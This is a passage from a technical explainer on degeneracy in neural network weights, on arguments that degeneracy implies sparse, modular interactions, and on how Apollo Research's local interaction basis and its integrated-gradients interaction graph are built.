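These Jacobians can change when W changes, unlike the activations that W takes as input, so zero curvature doesn't guarantee that the weights can change without affecting the loss. For example, if the next unit squares its input, it outputs (wa)². At w = 0 the Jacobian is zero on every input. The behavioural loss around that point is w⁴ times the average of a⁴, so it has zero curvature at w = 0, but any change to w raises it.

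With ReLUs, the outputs depend linearly on any one layer's weights until some unit switches on or off. Moving along a flat direction within a single layer therefore leaves the outputs unchanged at first, but moving along one that involves two layers may change them. For example, if a ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, changing only one set has no effect. Changing both by an amount t can change the output by about t² and the loss by about t⁴.

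Shirodkar developed a test for units like this that tracks how quickly the Fisher information grows along a chosen direction, which gives the power k for which the output changes as tᵏ. The theory predicts k = 2 for GELU and k = 3 for a squared ReLU. In small vision transformers trained from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes, the test gave about 2.0 and 3.00. Not all trained networks have this kind of degeneracy. The fine-tuned DINOv2 had no dead units, and even the unit with the smallest weights in each block had a combined norm between 44% and 73% of the block's median.

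Bushnaq and colleagues also say that if the Jacobians between two later layers lose a dimension, the Jacobians from every earlier layer to the output must lose one too. This is true for linear layers but can fail with ReLUs. Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, the sum of two ReLU units' activations, so it does not depend on the difference between them. On inputs where only one unit is active, the output depends only on that unit's preactivation. If the dataset includes such inputs for each unit, the Jacobians with respect to the preactivations span both dimensions over the whole dataset.

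### Units and attention heads that act together

Two ReLU units are *synchronised* if they fire on exactly the same inputs in the dataset. When they fire, they output their preactivations unchanged, so adjusting the outgoing weights can cancel the effect of mixing the two units. For example, if the units have preactivations p₁ and p₂ and outgoing weights b₁ and b₂, replacing p₁ with p₁ + 0.5p₂ and b₂ with b₂ − 0.5b₁ leaves their total contribution, b₁p₁ + b₂p₂, unchanged.

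The mixed units must still fire on the same inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues ensure this by allowing only mixing matrices without negative entries, because a positive mixture of numbers that share a sign keeps that sign. A block of s synchronised units has an s-by-s mixing matrix and therefore s² free directions. Four units in blocks of 2, 1 and 1 have 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 free directions. If no two units were synchronised, they would have only 4, which are the ordinary rescalings of single ReLU units. If all four fired together, they would have 16, and the weight matrices on either side would act as a single matrix.

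The count may already include some of these directions. Two synchronised units that both read a single number x have four weights. When they fire, they contribute (b₁w₁ + b₂w₂)x to the output. The weights affect this only through the sum in brackets, so three directions are free. But the formula s² alone gives four. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace s with the number of dimensions that the block's preactivations span, which here is 1. That gives one direction, and dependent activations and dependent Jacobians each add one more, for a total of three.

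They don't expect exact synchronisation to be common in real models, and they also allow for units whose activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs. But they give no figures for how often this looser case occurs. The argument needs a piecewise linear activation function such as ReLU, so it doesn't apply exactly to GPT-2, which uses GELU.

Attention heads have a similar freedom. If two heads in the same layer have the same attention patterns on every input, they act as one head with twice as many value entries. For heads with 64 value entries each, the combined symmetry has 128² = 16,384 dimensions, compared with 8,192 for the two heads separately. Any invertible mixing of the value entries works, because changing the value matrices doesn't affect that layer's attention patterns. Bushnaq and colleagues derived most of their formulas only for fully connected networks. They say the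 results generalise to transformers but don't show how.

### What the list leaves out

Bushnaq and colleagues present these three sources as a starting point and don't expect the list to be complete. It misses the simple case of a weight whose input is nonzero only when the unit it feeds is switched off. The weight can change without affecting the output, as long as the change doesn't switch the unit on. This degeneracy doesn't require dependent activations, dependent Jacobians or synchronised units.

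*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives a longer list, including dead ReLUs, ReLUs that are always active, zero weights and duplicate neurons. Most of these are special cases of the three sources. For example, duplicate neurons have dependent activations, and ReLUs that are always active are synchronised.

The sum of squares can also undercount the free directions. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) derives the same kind of sum for networks with one hidden layer, no biases and two firing patterns, but only as a lower bound on the number of free directions. One of its examples has three inputs, four hidden units and three outputs, which makes 24 weights. For blocks of 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 2² + 1² + 1² = 6, so the formula gives 24 − 6 = 18 effective parameters.

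On each of the two firing patterns, the network multiplies its input by a 3-by-3 matrix. The two matrices have 18 entries, but these can't all vary independently. Suppose two units fire only on the first pattern, one fires only on the second, and one fires on both. The second matrix then depends on just two units, so its determinant must be zero. This leaves at most 17 independent numbers and therefore at least seven free directions. In general, the hidden activations and Jacobians in this network both span all four dimensions, so they don't explain the seventh direction. It comes from moving part of the computation between the unit that fires on both patterns and the others.

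If the outputs must stay the same on every possible input, the weights usually have only four free directions. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, proved that a network of this type then has exactly one free direction per hidden unit, its ordinary rescaling, provided every unit has some nonzero outgoing weight and no two units have parallel incoming weights. The classification of shallow networks in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* also requires exact equality, on all non-negative inputs, so it doesn't identify the further changes that a particular dataset allows.

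### Inputs outside the training data

Removing a data-dependent freedom could discard weights that matter on unfamiliar inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that training often uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. If the activations on the training data are always zero along some direction, the weights applied to that direction don't affect the training outputs, so the loss gradient doesn't counteract the shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, each step would shrink these weights by 0.006%, or tenfold in about 38,000 steps. Activity in that direction on a new input would eventually have almost no effect on the network's output.

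For the duplicate neurons, weight decay would turn the outgoing weights (3, −2) into (0.5, 0.5), so a new input that activated only the first neuron would give 0.5 instead of 3. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this one way weight decay improves generalisation. Ignoring an unfamiliar signal is a cautious default, but the training data don't determine whether 0.5 or 3 is the better answer.

The argument is simplest for plain gradient descent, whose updates to W are combinations of training-data activations and so never move the weights along unused directions. Adam can move the weights along these directions, even though the loss doesn't depend on them. Weight decay doesn't make synchronised units safe to mix. It favours mixtures with small weights, but different mixtures still give different outputs on a new input that activates only one of the units. In the mixing example above, an input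 with p₁ = 1 and p₂ = −1 gives b₁ before the mixing and b₁/2 after it.

In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) measured how much of the flatness depends on the inputs. They trained ReLU networks on 6,000 images of handwritten digits and counted the independent directions in weight space that changed the outputs to first order. One network had three hidden layers of 30 units and 25,720 weights and biases. Rescaling gives one direction per hidden unit that leaves the outputs unchanged, 90 in total, so the count could be at most 25,630.

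On the training images, the count fell steadily during training. It also fell on test images, but more slowly. On 20,000 inputs of random noise, it started at the maximum and was still 24,769 at the end, so at most 3.4% of the possible directions were flat on those inputs. In most of the other networks, the count on random inputs stayed at or very near the maximum. In the wider networks, the counts on real images fell far below the maximum. Part of this gap is probably due to pixels that are black in every image, because the weights applied to those pixels have no effect on the output for these images.

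These experiments don't test the weight-decay argument. A weight can be zero and still count as a direction that matters on random inputs, because changing it would affect the output. The experiments also measure only total flatness, not the separate contributions of dependent activations, dependent Jacobians and synchronised units.

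## The 2024 argument that degeneracy implies sparse interactions and modules

Bushnaq and colleagues expected a network to be easier to read without its redundant weights. To make this precise, they showed how to rewrite a ReLU network so that free directions in its weights become missing interactions between layers. They also argued that networks made of modules, meaning parts that exchange little information, should have more free directions. Neither claim appears in the abstract of the paper's workshop version.

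### Disconnecting redundant activations

The rewriting starts with linearly dependent activations. Suppose a layer has three activations and a₃ = a₁ + a₂ on every input in the dataset. A unit in the next layer with weights (1, 2, 1) receives a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃, which equals 2a₁ + 3a₂, so the weights (2, 3, 0) give it the same preactivation. Rewriting every unit's weights this way disconnects a₃ from the next layer without changing any output on the dataset.

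In general, if the activations span only r dimensions, one can keep r independent activations and write each of the others as a combination of them, aₖ = Σⱼ cₖⱼaⱼ. The new weights are

W̃ᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ + Σₖ Wᵢₖcₖⱼ

for the activations that stay, and zero for the redundant ones. Each redundant activation loses its connection to every unit in the next layer. One linear relation creates the same number of free directions, so every free direction from this source removes one interaction.

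The rewriting guarantees only a minimum number of zeros, and the original weights may have had more. A unit with weights (0, 0, 1) takes input only from a₃, but after the rewriting it takes input from both a₁ and a₂. Dropping a₂ instead of a₃ would have left it with a single connection. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the final graph as invariant to weight changes that exploit these freedoms, but that is true only after someone has chosen which activations to keep, and they give no rule for choosing.

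The rewriting also shrinks the layer more than it makes the connections sparse. In the earlier example, where 768 activations span 700 dimensions and feed 3,072 units, each of the 700 remaining activations may still connect to every unit.

### New coordinates for synchronised units

Synchronised ReLU units fire on exactly the same inputs, which allows a change of coordinates among them. For example, suppose that two such units, with activations h₁ and h₂, have preactivations 2x₁ − x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁, where x₁ and x₂ are the network's inputs. Each unit depends on both inputs, which makes four interactions. The activations can be replaced by the coordinates (2h₁ + h₂)/3 and (h₁ + 2h₂)/3, which equal x₁ and x₂ when the units fire and zero when they don't. Each new coordinate depends on only one input, so two of the four interactions disappear.

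To get the new coordinates for a block of s synchronised units, Bushnaq and colleagues take s of the remaining activations in the previous layer and multiply the units by the inverse of the s-by-s block of weights between them. In the new coordinates this block of weights becomes the identity matrix, which has s² − s zeros. The synchronised units have s² free directions, of which s are the ordinary rescalings of single ReLU units, so each of the other free directions removes one interaction. Multiplying the next layer's weights by the inverse of the change keeps the network's outputs the same. The zeros from the redundant activations also remain, because the change only mixes units that were already disconnected from them. Bushnaq and colleagues then repeat both operations on each layer, from the input to the output.

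The proof has a gap where it moves the change of coordinates inside the ReLU. This step is valid if the inverse matrix has no negative entries. Bushnaq and colleagues imposed this condition when they counted the free directions, but an inverse need not satisfy it. For example, let the preactivations be x₁ + x₂ and x₂, so that the first new coordinate is h₁ − h₂. On the input (−1, 2), both units fire and the coordinate is −1. On the input (−1, −2), neither unit fires and the coordinate is 0. Only x₂ changed, so the first coordinate still depends on x₂ even though the weight between them is now zero, because x₂ determines whether the units fire on these inputs.

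Even where the proof works, synchronisation guarantees few zero interactions. If all 3,072 units in the layer above were ReLUs and formed synchronised pairs, each pair would lose two interactions, for a total of 3,072 out of about 2.15 million, or 0.14%. The construction also does not use dependent Jacobians.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the procedure impractical because it is cumbersome to extend to approximate dependencies, the kind that real networks have. If a₃ only roughly equals a₁ + a₂, disconnecting it introduces an error in every unit that took it as input, and later layers can amplify the error. Inverting a block of weights can be worse. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) has an inverse with entries of magnitude about 100. If only one of the two units is active, with an activation of 0.1, the new coordinates are about 10 and −10, although the rewritten graph shows them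 as copies of two activations in the previous layer. Bushnaq and colleagues offer the construction as a first example of the link between degeneracy and sparsity, and the interaction basis as the practical method.

### Why separate modules should be more degenerate

Bushnaq's interest in modules goes back to a 2022 project on what makes learned systems modular, described in a series of forum posts called *Selection Theorems*. One of these posts, *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features* (McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, 2022), linked the breadth of a minimum to the number and size of a network's independent features. Bushnaq explained in the comments that the three were looking for an elementary unit with which to define modularity.

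The 2024 argument starts with two modules that read different inputs and produce different outputs. If no weights connect them, the behavioural loss is the sum of one loss for each module. The total is below ε if both losses are below ε/2, and only if both are below ε. As ε decreases, the low-loss volume therefore shrinks like the product of the two modules' low-loss volumes, so their learning coefficients add up. Their numbers of free directions also add up, because moving along a free direction in one module never blocks a free direction in the other.

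Connected modules don't have this guarantee, because their free directions can interfere. For example, with the loss w₁²w₂², moving either weight alone from zero leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both raises it. If the second module reads some activations inside the first, only the first module's free directions that leave these activations unchanged are certain not to interfere. Bushnaq and colleagues express this by adding a penalty to the first module's loss for any change in the activations that the second module reads. The penalty can remove free directions, so more connections should mean a higher effective parameter count.

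Some evidence suggests that interactions between parts of a network also appear in its loss landscape. When Ji and colleagues changed the weights of two components of Pythia-1B together, the increase in loss differed from the sum of the increases from changing each separately. The extra curvature tracked how much the effect of removing both components differed from the sum of the effects of removing each one. This supports the assumption that components that interact in the computation also interact in weight space, but it doesn't test whether modular networks are more degenerate.

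The main gap, which Bushnaq and colleagues admit, is that they hold the weights between the modules fixed. A small linear network shows why this matters. Let the outputs be

y₁ = w₂w₁x₁ and y₂ = ux₂ + w₃w₁x₁.

The first module contains w₁ and w₂, the second contains u, and w₃ feeds the activation w₁x₁ into the second module. The original values of w₁, w₂ and u are 1, and the original value of w₃ is c. If the inputs are uncorrelated and their squares average 1, the behavioural loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² + (u − 1)² + (w₁w₃ − c)².

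| | Effective parameters with w₃ fixed | Effective parameters with w₃ free |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modules (c = 0) | 2 | 3 |
| Connected modules (c = 1) | 3 | 3 |

With w₃ fixed at zero, w₁ can grow while w₂ shrinks without changing the output. With w₃ fixed at 1, this would change the second output, so the free direction disappears. If w₃ can also move, it can shrink along with w₂, which restores the free direction. The separate modules then have no advantage, because they gain a parameter but no new free direction. Moving w₃ away from zero would connect them and change the output.

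This example doesn't show that the advantage always disappears. Bushnaq and colleagues say they haven't characterised the free directions that involve connecting weights and can't confidently conclude that more separate modules mean a lower count overall. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an offsetting advantage, so they expect modular ones to have the lower count, all else equal.

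### Why connection strengths add logarithmically

Real connections vary in strength, so Bushnaq and colleagues asked how two weak connections compare with one strong one. Suppose the second module reads an activation through a weight w between 0 and 1. Changing that activation by δ changes the loss by about w²δ², so the loss stays within the tolerance ε as long as

|δ| < √ε/w.

If the activation can change by at most 1, a connection weaker than √ε has no effect at this tolerance. A stronger connection can be written as w = ε^k, with k between 0 and ½. It limits δ² to ε/w² = ε^(1−2k), as a connection of strength 1 would at the looser tolerance ε^(1−2k).

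Bushnaq and colleagues assume that the constraints are independent and that every connection of strength 1 would remove the same number of free directions, g₁. It would then multiply the low-loss volume by about ε^(g₁/2). At the looser tolerance, the factor is ε^((1−2k)g₁/2), so a connection of strength w counts as

g = (1 − 2k)·g₁ = (1 − 2·log w/log ε)·g₁ = g₁ · log(w/√ε)/log(1/√ε).

The last denominator is the same for every connection, so the total cost of several connections is proportional to the sum of log(w/√ε). With ε = 10⁻⁴, √ε is 0.01:

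| Connection strength | Largest allowed change in the activation | Cost relative to strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore count as much as one of strength 1. Each weak connection restricts its activation to a tenth of the range, so together they leave a hundredth of the volume, the same as the strong connection alone. This comparison depends on the tolerance, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ the two weak connections would count as much as one of strength 10.

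The logarithmic rule measures how much volume the connections have removed in total. It therefore doesn't follow from Bushnaq and colleagues' own definition of the effective parameter count, which is based on how quickly the volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. For any fixed w above √ε, the allowed range √ε/w shrinks in proportion to √ε, so by that definition each of these connections counts as one full parameter. The two weak connections then count as two parameters and the strong one counts as one.

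Bushnaq and colleagues call the rule a rough approximation, since real constraints are rarely independent. They propose using it to find modules, dividing the network to minimize the sum of these logarithms over connections between modules. Apollo Research calls the metric preliminary and, in its experiments, uses a related score that also takes the logarithm of each connection's strength.

### Whether training finds modules

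Even if separate modules lowered the effective parameter count, this would favour modular solutions only if their loss was low enough. *Patterning* (2026) describes the learning coefficient as determining which algorithm Bayesian learning prefers among solutions with equal loss. By the free-energy formula, with a million examples, lowering the coefficient by 10 offsets an increase in loss of at most about 0.00014.

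Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may have no modular solutions at low loss, or far fewer modular than non-modular ones. The evidence from ordinary training is mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 2021 work in which image classifiers had more modular weights than comparable random networks. But in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, Golechha (2024) found pretrained models "highly unclusterable" and had to add a term to the training loss to make models form separate clusters.

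A more direct test uses a task designed to have a modular solution. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Four separate modules would have been enough. Ordinary training instead mixed the inputs in the early layers and separated them again later. Adding noise of a constant size to the activations didn't produce modules. By their analysis, weight decay shouldn't either, because rotating the hidden activations doesn't change the sum of the squared weights. Modules appeared only when the noise grew with the activation.

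Qian and colleagues explain that modular solutions are "vanishing subspaces" of all the solutions. A linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs shows how this can happen. To return its inputs unchanged, it can multiply them by any invertible 2-by-2 matrix and then by the inverse. These solutions form a four-dimensional family, but the modular ones, in which each hidden neuron handles a single input, form only two-dimensional subsets of it. Exact weight symmetries connect all the solutions, so the modular ones have the same learning coefficient as the rest, and degeneracy does not favor them.

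In that network, a change of basis would make every solution modular, so Qian and colleagues' networks may have had modules that their neuron-by-neuron test missed. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found such a case in a recurrent network with tanh units, trained on 11 cognitive tasks. They looked for two parts of the network's activity, each needed for one task but not the other, and scored how selectively the removal of each part damaged its own task. The best division into whole neurons scored 0.08. Allowing a rotation first raised the score to 0.37, and allowing a general linear change of basis raised it to 0.47. However, Saha and colleagues trained the change of basis to separate two tasks they had chosen in advance, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to find modules without knowing in advance what the modules do.

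## How the local interaction basis is built

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed coordinates called the *interaction basis*, which depend on how much a layer's activations vary over a dataset and how strongly the network's output responds to them. Apollo Research then tested a variant, the *local interaction basis* (LIB), which uses the next layer's response instead of the output's.

Both methods look for a basis, so they assume there is no superposition. Apollo Research chose this assumption because it wanted to start with the simplest version of the theory and because other researchers were already pursuing approaches that assumed superposition.

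### Diagonalising two Gram matrices

Let f be a layer's activations and J the Jacobian of the network's outputs with respect to f. The interaction basis uses two Gram matrices:

G = mean(f fᵀ) and M = mean(JᵀJ).

A direction with a zero eigenvalue in G has no activity, and one with a zero eigenvalue in M has no first-order effect on the output. Under K-FAC's approximation, both kinds produce flat directions in weight space, so Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a basis in which they could drop both.

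This requires coordinates that make G and M diagonal at the same time. A rotation can diagonalise one symmetric matrix but usually not two, so the method also stretches the axes:

1. Rotate the activations to the eigenvectors of G, drop the directions with no activity and divide each remaining coordinate by its root-mean-square size. This is *whitening*, and it turns G into the identity matrix.
2. Compute M in the whitened coordinates and rotate to its eigenvectors. This makes M diagonal and leaves G unchanged, because rotating the identity matrix has no effect.
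3. Drop the directions where M has eigenvalue zero, and rescale the others.

For the duplicate neurons, whitening drops the inactive direction (1, −1) and leaves a single coordinate equal to their shared activation. The output's derivative with respect to this coordinate is 1 whether the outgoing weights are (0.5, 0.5) or (3, −2), so both networks get the same feature.

The result also doesn't depend on the starting coordinates. Suppose someone replaces f with Rf, where R is any invertible matrix, and multiplies the next layer's weights by the inverse of R. Whitening turns the Gram matrix into the identity in both versions, so the two sets of whitened activations can differ only by a rotation or reflection Q. In the second version, the whitened M becomes QMQᵀ. Q therefore transforms the eigenvectors and the activations in the same way, so each activation vector keeps the same coordinates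 along the eigenvectors.

Two ambiguities remain. An eigenvector can point either way, so a feature's sign is arbitrary. If several eigenvalues of M are equal, any rotation among their eigenvectors is equally valid. The basis does not use synchronised ReLU units, the third source of degeneracy that Bushnaq and colleagues described.

### From the last layer to the first

LIB replaces the Jacobians to the output with Jacobians to the next layer's features. Those features must be computed first, so the calculation starts at the last layer and works backwards. Before this, one picks the layers to include, usually ones close together, and adds a constant entry of 1 to each layer's activations to account for the biases.

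For the last layer, LIB subtracts the mean activations and rotates to the principal components, without rescaling them. For every earlier layer, it does the following:

1. Subtract the mean of each activation over the dataset.
2. Rotate to the principal components.
3. Drop components whose variance is almost zero (below 10⁻¹⁵ by default).
4. Divide each remaining component by its standard deviation.
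5. On every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's LIB features with respect to these whitened components.
6. Stack all the Jacobians into one tall matrix and rotate to its right singular vectors. (In practice, one adds up JᵀJ over the inputs and finds the eigenvectors of the average, M, which is much smaller.)
7. Drop the directions whose singular values are almost zero.
8. Multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue in M.

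Steps 1 to 4 are the whitening described earlier, with centring added. LIB excludes the constant entry from both rotations, so that entry remains a separate feature.

Together, the steps multiply the activations by a single matrix,

C = Λ^½ · V · (D^½)⁺ · U · H,

which acts from right to left:

| Factor | Definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| H | The identity, with each activation's mean subtracted through the constant entry | Centres the activations |
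| U | Rows are the eigenvectors of the centred Gram matrix | Rotates to the principal components |
| (D^½)⁺ | D is diagonal and contains the variances of the components; ⁺ inverts the nonzero entries and leaves the zeros | Whitens the components and drops inactive ones |
| V | Rows are the eigenvectors of M, computed in whitened coordinates | Rotates to the right singular vectors of the Jacobians |
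| Λ^½ | Λ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues of M | Scales each feature by its effect on the next layer |

After whitening, a step of length 1 in any direction is one standard deviation. Each eigenvalue of M is therefore, to first order, the average squared change in the next layer's features when the corresponding feature moves by one standard deviation. The last factor scales each feature so that its variance equals its eigenvalue.

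LIB computes derivatives only between adjacent layers, but its scaling also carries importance back from later layers. If a feature in the next layer has little effect on the layers after it, LIB has already scaled it down, so the Jacobians to it are small too. A direction in the current layer that affects only this feature then gets a small eigenvalue, even if it affects the feature strongly.

Where the graph ends can affect LIB's features, because LIB uses ordinary principal components in the last layer, and these change when that layer's coordinates are rescaled. This is reasonable if the last layer contains the network's outputs, whose scale isn't arbitrary. If the graph stops at a hidden layer, that layer's scale influences the features in all earlier layers.

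### An example with two activations

Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations, f₁ and f₂, with mean zero and variances 100 and 1. The next layer is the last and has two linear units, which output 0.01f₁ and f₂.

PCA ranks f₁ first because it has a hundred times the variance of f₂. But the unit that takes f₁ as input has a variance of 0.01² × 100 = 0.01, while the other unit has a variance of 1.

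LIB starts by dividing the activations by their standard deviations, which gives f₁/10 and f₂. The next layer's derivatives with respect to these are 0.1 and 1, so M has eigenvalues 0.01 and 1. No rotation is necessary, and the last step multiplies the whitened activations by 0.1 and 1:

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the activation | 100 | 1 |
| Weight to the next layer | 0.01 | 1 |
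| Derivative after whitening | 0.1 | 1 |
| LIB feature | 0.01f₁ | f₂ |
| Variance of the LIB feature | 0.01 | 1 |

LIB therefore ranks the second direction first. Multiplying f₁ by 0.05 and its outgoing weight by 20 would reduce the variance of f₁ to 0.25 and reverse PCA's ranking, but the LIB features would stay the same. If both activations fed a single unit that output 0.01f₁ + f₂, all the Jacobians would point in the same direction, and LIB would keep this sum as its only feature.

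The main text of Bushnaq and colleagues prints the last scaling as an inverse, which would divide each feature by the square root of its eigenvalue. In the example, this would give variances of 100 and 1 again and make the less important feature the larger one. An appendix to the same paper multiplies instead, as the method that Apollo Research implemented does. Both versions drop directions with eigenvalue zero. (In one place, Apollo Research also prints V and Λ^½ in the opposite order, which would scale the coordinates before rotating them. The order given here matches its main formula and its pseudocode.)

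The documentation of the software library *rib (LIB)* shows that the code went through several versions. It gives four formulas for the basis and two for the edges of the interaction graph, and describes the recommended combination as the "most up-to-date and possibly correct version".

### Linear networks and ReLU networks

In a deep linear network, LIB minimises the interactions between layers. For the last two layers, ignoring centring, the outputs are W′f̃, where f̃ is the whitened activations and W′ is the weights that act on them. The singular value decomposition of W′ is PΣQᵀ, where the columns of P and Q are perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values.

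Because the Gram matrix of f̃ is the identity, that of the outputs is

W′W′ᵀ = PΣ²Pᵀ.

The principal components of the outputs are therefore the columns of P, and the last layer's features are PᵀW′f̃ = ΣQᵀf̃. The Jacobian of these features is ΣQᵀ on every input, which gives

M = QΣ²Qᵀ.

V is therefore Qᵀ and Λ^½ is Σ, so the earlier layer's features are also ΣQᵀf̃. Each feature passes its value unchanged to one feature in the last layer and affects no other.

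The same argument applies to the previous layer. Its whitened activations feed into features that are already uncorrelated, so the right singular vectors again match those features one to one. LIB thus turns a network of any depth into separate chains, one for each principal component of the output.

This proof uses the fact that a linear network has the same Jacobian on every input. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian varies with the input, and different inputs can require different rotations. Apollo Research says that the singular vectors always give the sparsest interactions for a single input. For a whole dataset, stacking the Jacobians is a guess, and Apollo Research has not proved that it always gives the sparsest basis.

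The guess can fail. For example, let a₁ and a₂ be normally distributed activations with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the next layer compute ReLU(a₁) and ReLU(a₂). In these coordinates, only two of the four possible interactions exist. But LIB features are always uncorrelated, so LIB instead uses multiples of the sum and difference of a₁ and a₂, with variances of 0.75 and 0.25.

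The next layer's features are also a sum and a difference. When both ReLUs are active, each feature in the first layer affects only its counterpart in the next. When just one is active, both features in the first layer affect both in the next. This basis therefore has all four possible interactions, although another basis has only two.

If a₁ and a₂ were independent, M would have two equal eigenvalues, and every rotation would satisfy LIB's conditions. The sparse basis would be one valid choice, but LIB would not favor it over the others.

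### Changes for transformers

LIB requires each layer to be a function of the previous one. A transformer doesn't have this form, because the residual stream bypasses every attention layer and MLP. Apollo Research rewrites the transformer as an equivalent sequence of layers by including the residual stream in each layer's input and passing it through to the output.

LayerNorm rescales every coordinate of the residual stream using the variance, to which every coordinate contributes, so in an interaction graph everything would connect to everything. Apollo Research therefore splits the operation into two layers. The first calculates the variance and stores it as an additional feature, which LIB leaves out of its rotations. The second uses this feature to rescale the others. A GPT-2 block then has six sets of edges: one for attention, one for the MLP and two for each of the two LayerNorms.

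Token positions make the Jacobians computationally demanding. The PCA step treats each token as another data point, but attention lets a token's activations affect later tokens, so the Jacobians need an entry for each pair of features and each pair of positions. With 768 features and 1,024 tokens, that is (768 × 1,024)² entries, or about 600 billion, for one sequence and one pair of layers.

LIB needs only sums of the entries' squares and products, which it can estimate with random signs. Suppose a feature's derivatives at two output positions are 3 and 4, so their squares sum to 25. Multiplying each derivative by a random +1 or −1, adding the results and squaring gives 49 if the signs agree and 1 if they differ. The average is 25 because the products of derivatives at different positions cancel.

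One can apply the signs to the next layer's features before differentiating, so a single gradient calculation per feature covers all output positions. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the number of tokens instead of quadratically.

Apollo Research draws one set of signs per sequence. For MLPs this gives M exactly, because a token's activations affect only the same token, so there are no products to cancel. For attention, the error is usually small compared with the error from limited data. It is better to use extra computation for more sequences than for more draws per sequence, since each new sequence gets new signs anyway. Apollo Research also tried random signs for the sum over the next layer's features, but the errors were large even with as many draws as features.

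For GPT-2 small, Apollo Research ran the PCA for the first rotation on 50,000 sequences (about 51 million tokens) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. It calculated the Jacobians for the second rotation on only 500 sequences (512,000 tokens), which took about 24 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. For the much smaller TinyStories-1M, a model trained on simple children's stories, Apollo Research was able to calculate Jacobians on 50,000 sequences. It also tried the version with Jacobians to the final layer, got similar results and preferred LIB because it needed less compute.

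### Measuring interactions with integrated gradients

The basis gives the nodes of the *interaction graph*, and the edges measure how strongly each feature affects each feature in the next layer. The derivative of the later feature with respect to the earlier one isn't enough to measure this, because it can be large even when the earlier feature hardly varies.

Apollo Research uses *integrated gradients*. Let F be the function that turns one layer's features into the next layer's. On input x, the part of feature i in the next layer that comes from feature j is

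Aᵢⱼ(x) = f̂ⱼ(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ dα, with the derivative taken at z = αf̂(x).

The integral averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to the actual features, and multiplying this average by a feature's value gives that feature's contribution. Suppose a ReLU unit has two input features with values 3 and 4 and weights 2 and −1. Its preactivation is 6 − 4 = 2, so the unit is active and outputs 2. The contributions are 6 and −4. If the weights made the preactivation negative, both contributions would be zero.

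For ReLUs, one can skip the integral. The biases are now weights on the constant entry, so shrinking all the features by the same factor shrinks the preactivation without changing its sign, and the derivative stays the same along the integration path. Apollo Research uses the same shortcut for GELU, where it is only approximate.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post, defends this method with five requirements:

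- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function get the same contributions.
- **Completeness.** The contributions add up to the value of the feature they explain.
- **Sensitivity.** A feature that has no effect gets zero.
- **Linearity.** The contributions to a weighted sum of features are the weighted sum of the contributions to each.
- **Consistency under coordinate changes.** If one axis points exactly along the activation vector, that axis gets the whole contribution.

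According to the post, Eric Friedman showed in 2004 that the first four requirements leave only methods that integrate along some path, or averages of such methods. The post sketches a proof that adding the fifth leaves only integration along a straight line. The fifth requirement is important for LIB because LIB compares different bases for the same layer.

In the comments, a reader questioned whether contributions need to add up to the total and saw no reason to care about the derivative at the line's starting point. A reply defended the requirement that they add up, arguing that the numbers aren't really attributions without some bound of this kind.

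The choice of starting point, or *baseline*, is a known weakness of path methods. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) discusses the assumptions behind several choices for image classifiers. For hidden layers, Apollo Research considered zero and the average activation but found no principled way to choose. Starting from zero sets the constant entry to zero, which never happens in the real network. Starting from the average means contributions no longer add up across layers, because a layer's average output usually isn't its output on the average input.

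For all pairs between two layers of 768 features, integrated gradients take 768 backward passes for each step of the integral. Removing each interaction and measuring the effect would take 589,824 forward passes, though this method is faster for a single interaction.

One input isn't enough to build a graph. By the fifth requirement, all the influence on a single input belongs to the direction of its activation vector, so every input would get a feature of its own. The edge between two features is therefore the root mean square over the dataset,

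Eᵢⱼ = √mean(Aᵢⱼ(x)²).

Taking the root mean square prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling, as they would in a plain average. Apollo Research abandoned an earlier definition, which attributed the overall size of a feature across the dataset, because it found cases where such cancellation hid real interactions. However, edges averaged with the root mean square no longer satisfy completeness.

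LIB's last step, which rescales the features, matters because it affects these edges. Multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change its outgoing edges, because the derivative with respect to the feature shrinks by the same factor as its value grows. But its incoming edges grow in proportion. If the two activations with variances 100 and 1 kept their original scale, the edges into the first would tend to be large even though it has little effect on the next layer. LIB's scaling makes these edges a hundred times smaller.

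### Removing edges and finding modules

To test whether interactions are sparse, Apollo Research removes edges and measures how well the model still works. Removing the edge from feature j to feature i means setting j to zero when calculating i, while every other feature in the next layer still receives the true value of j. LIB has centred the features, so zero is j's average over the dataset. The rest of the network then runs normally on the altered layer.

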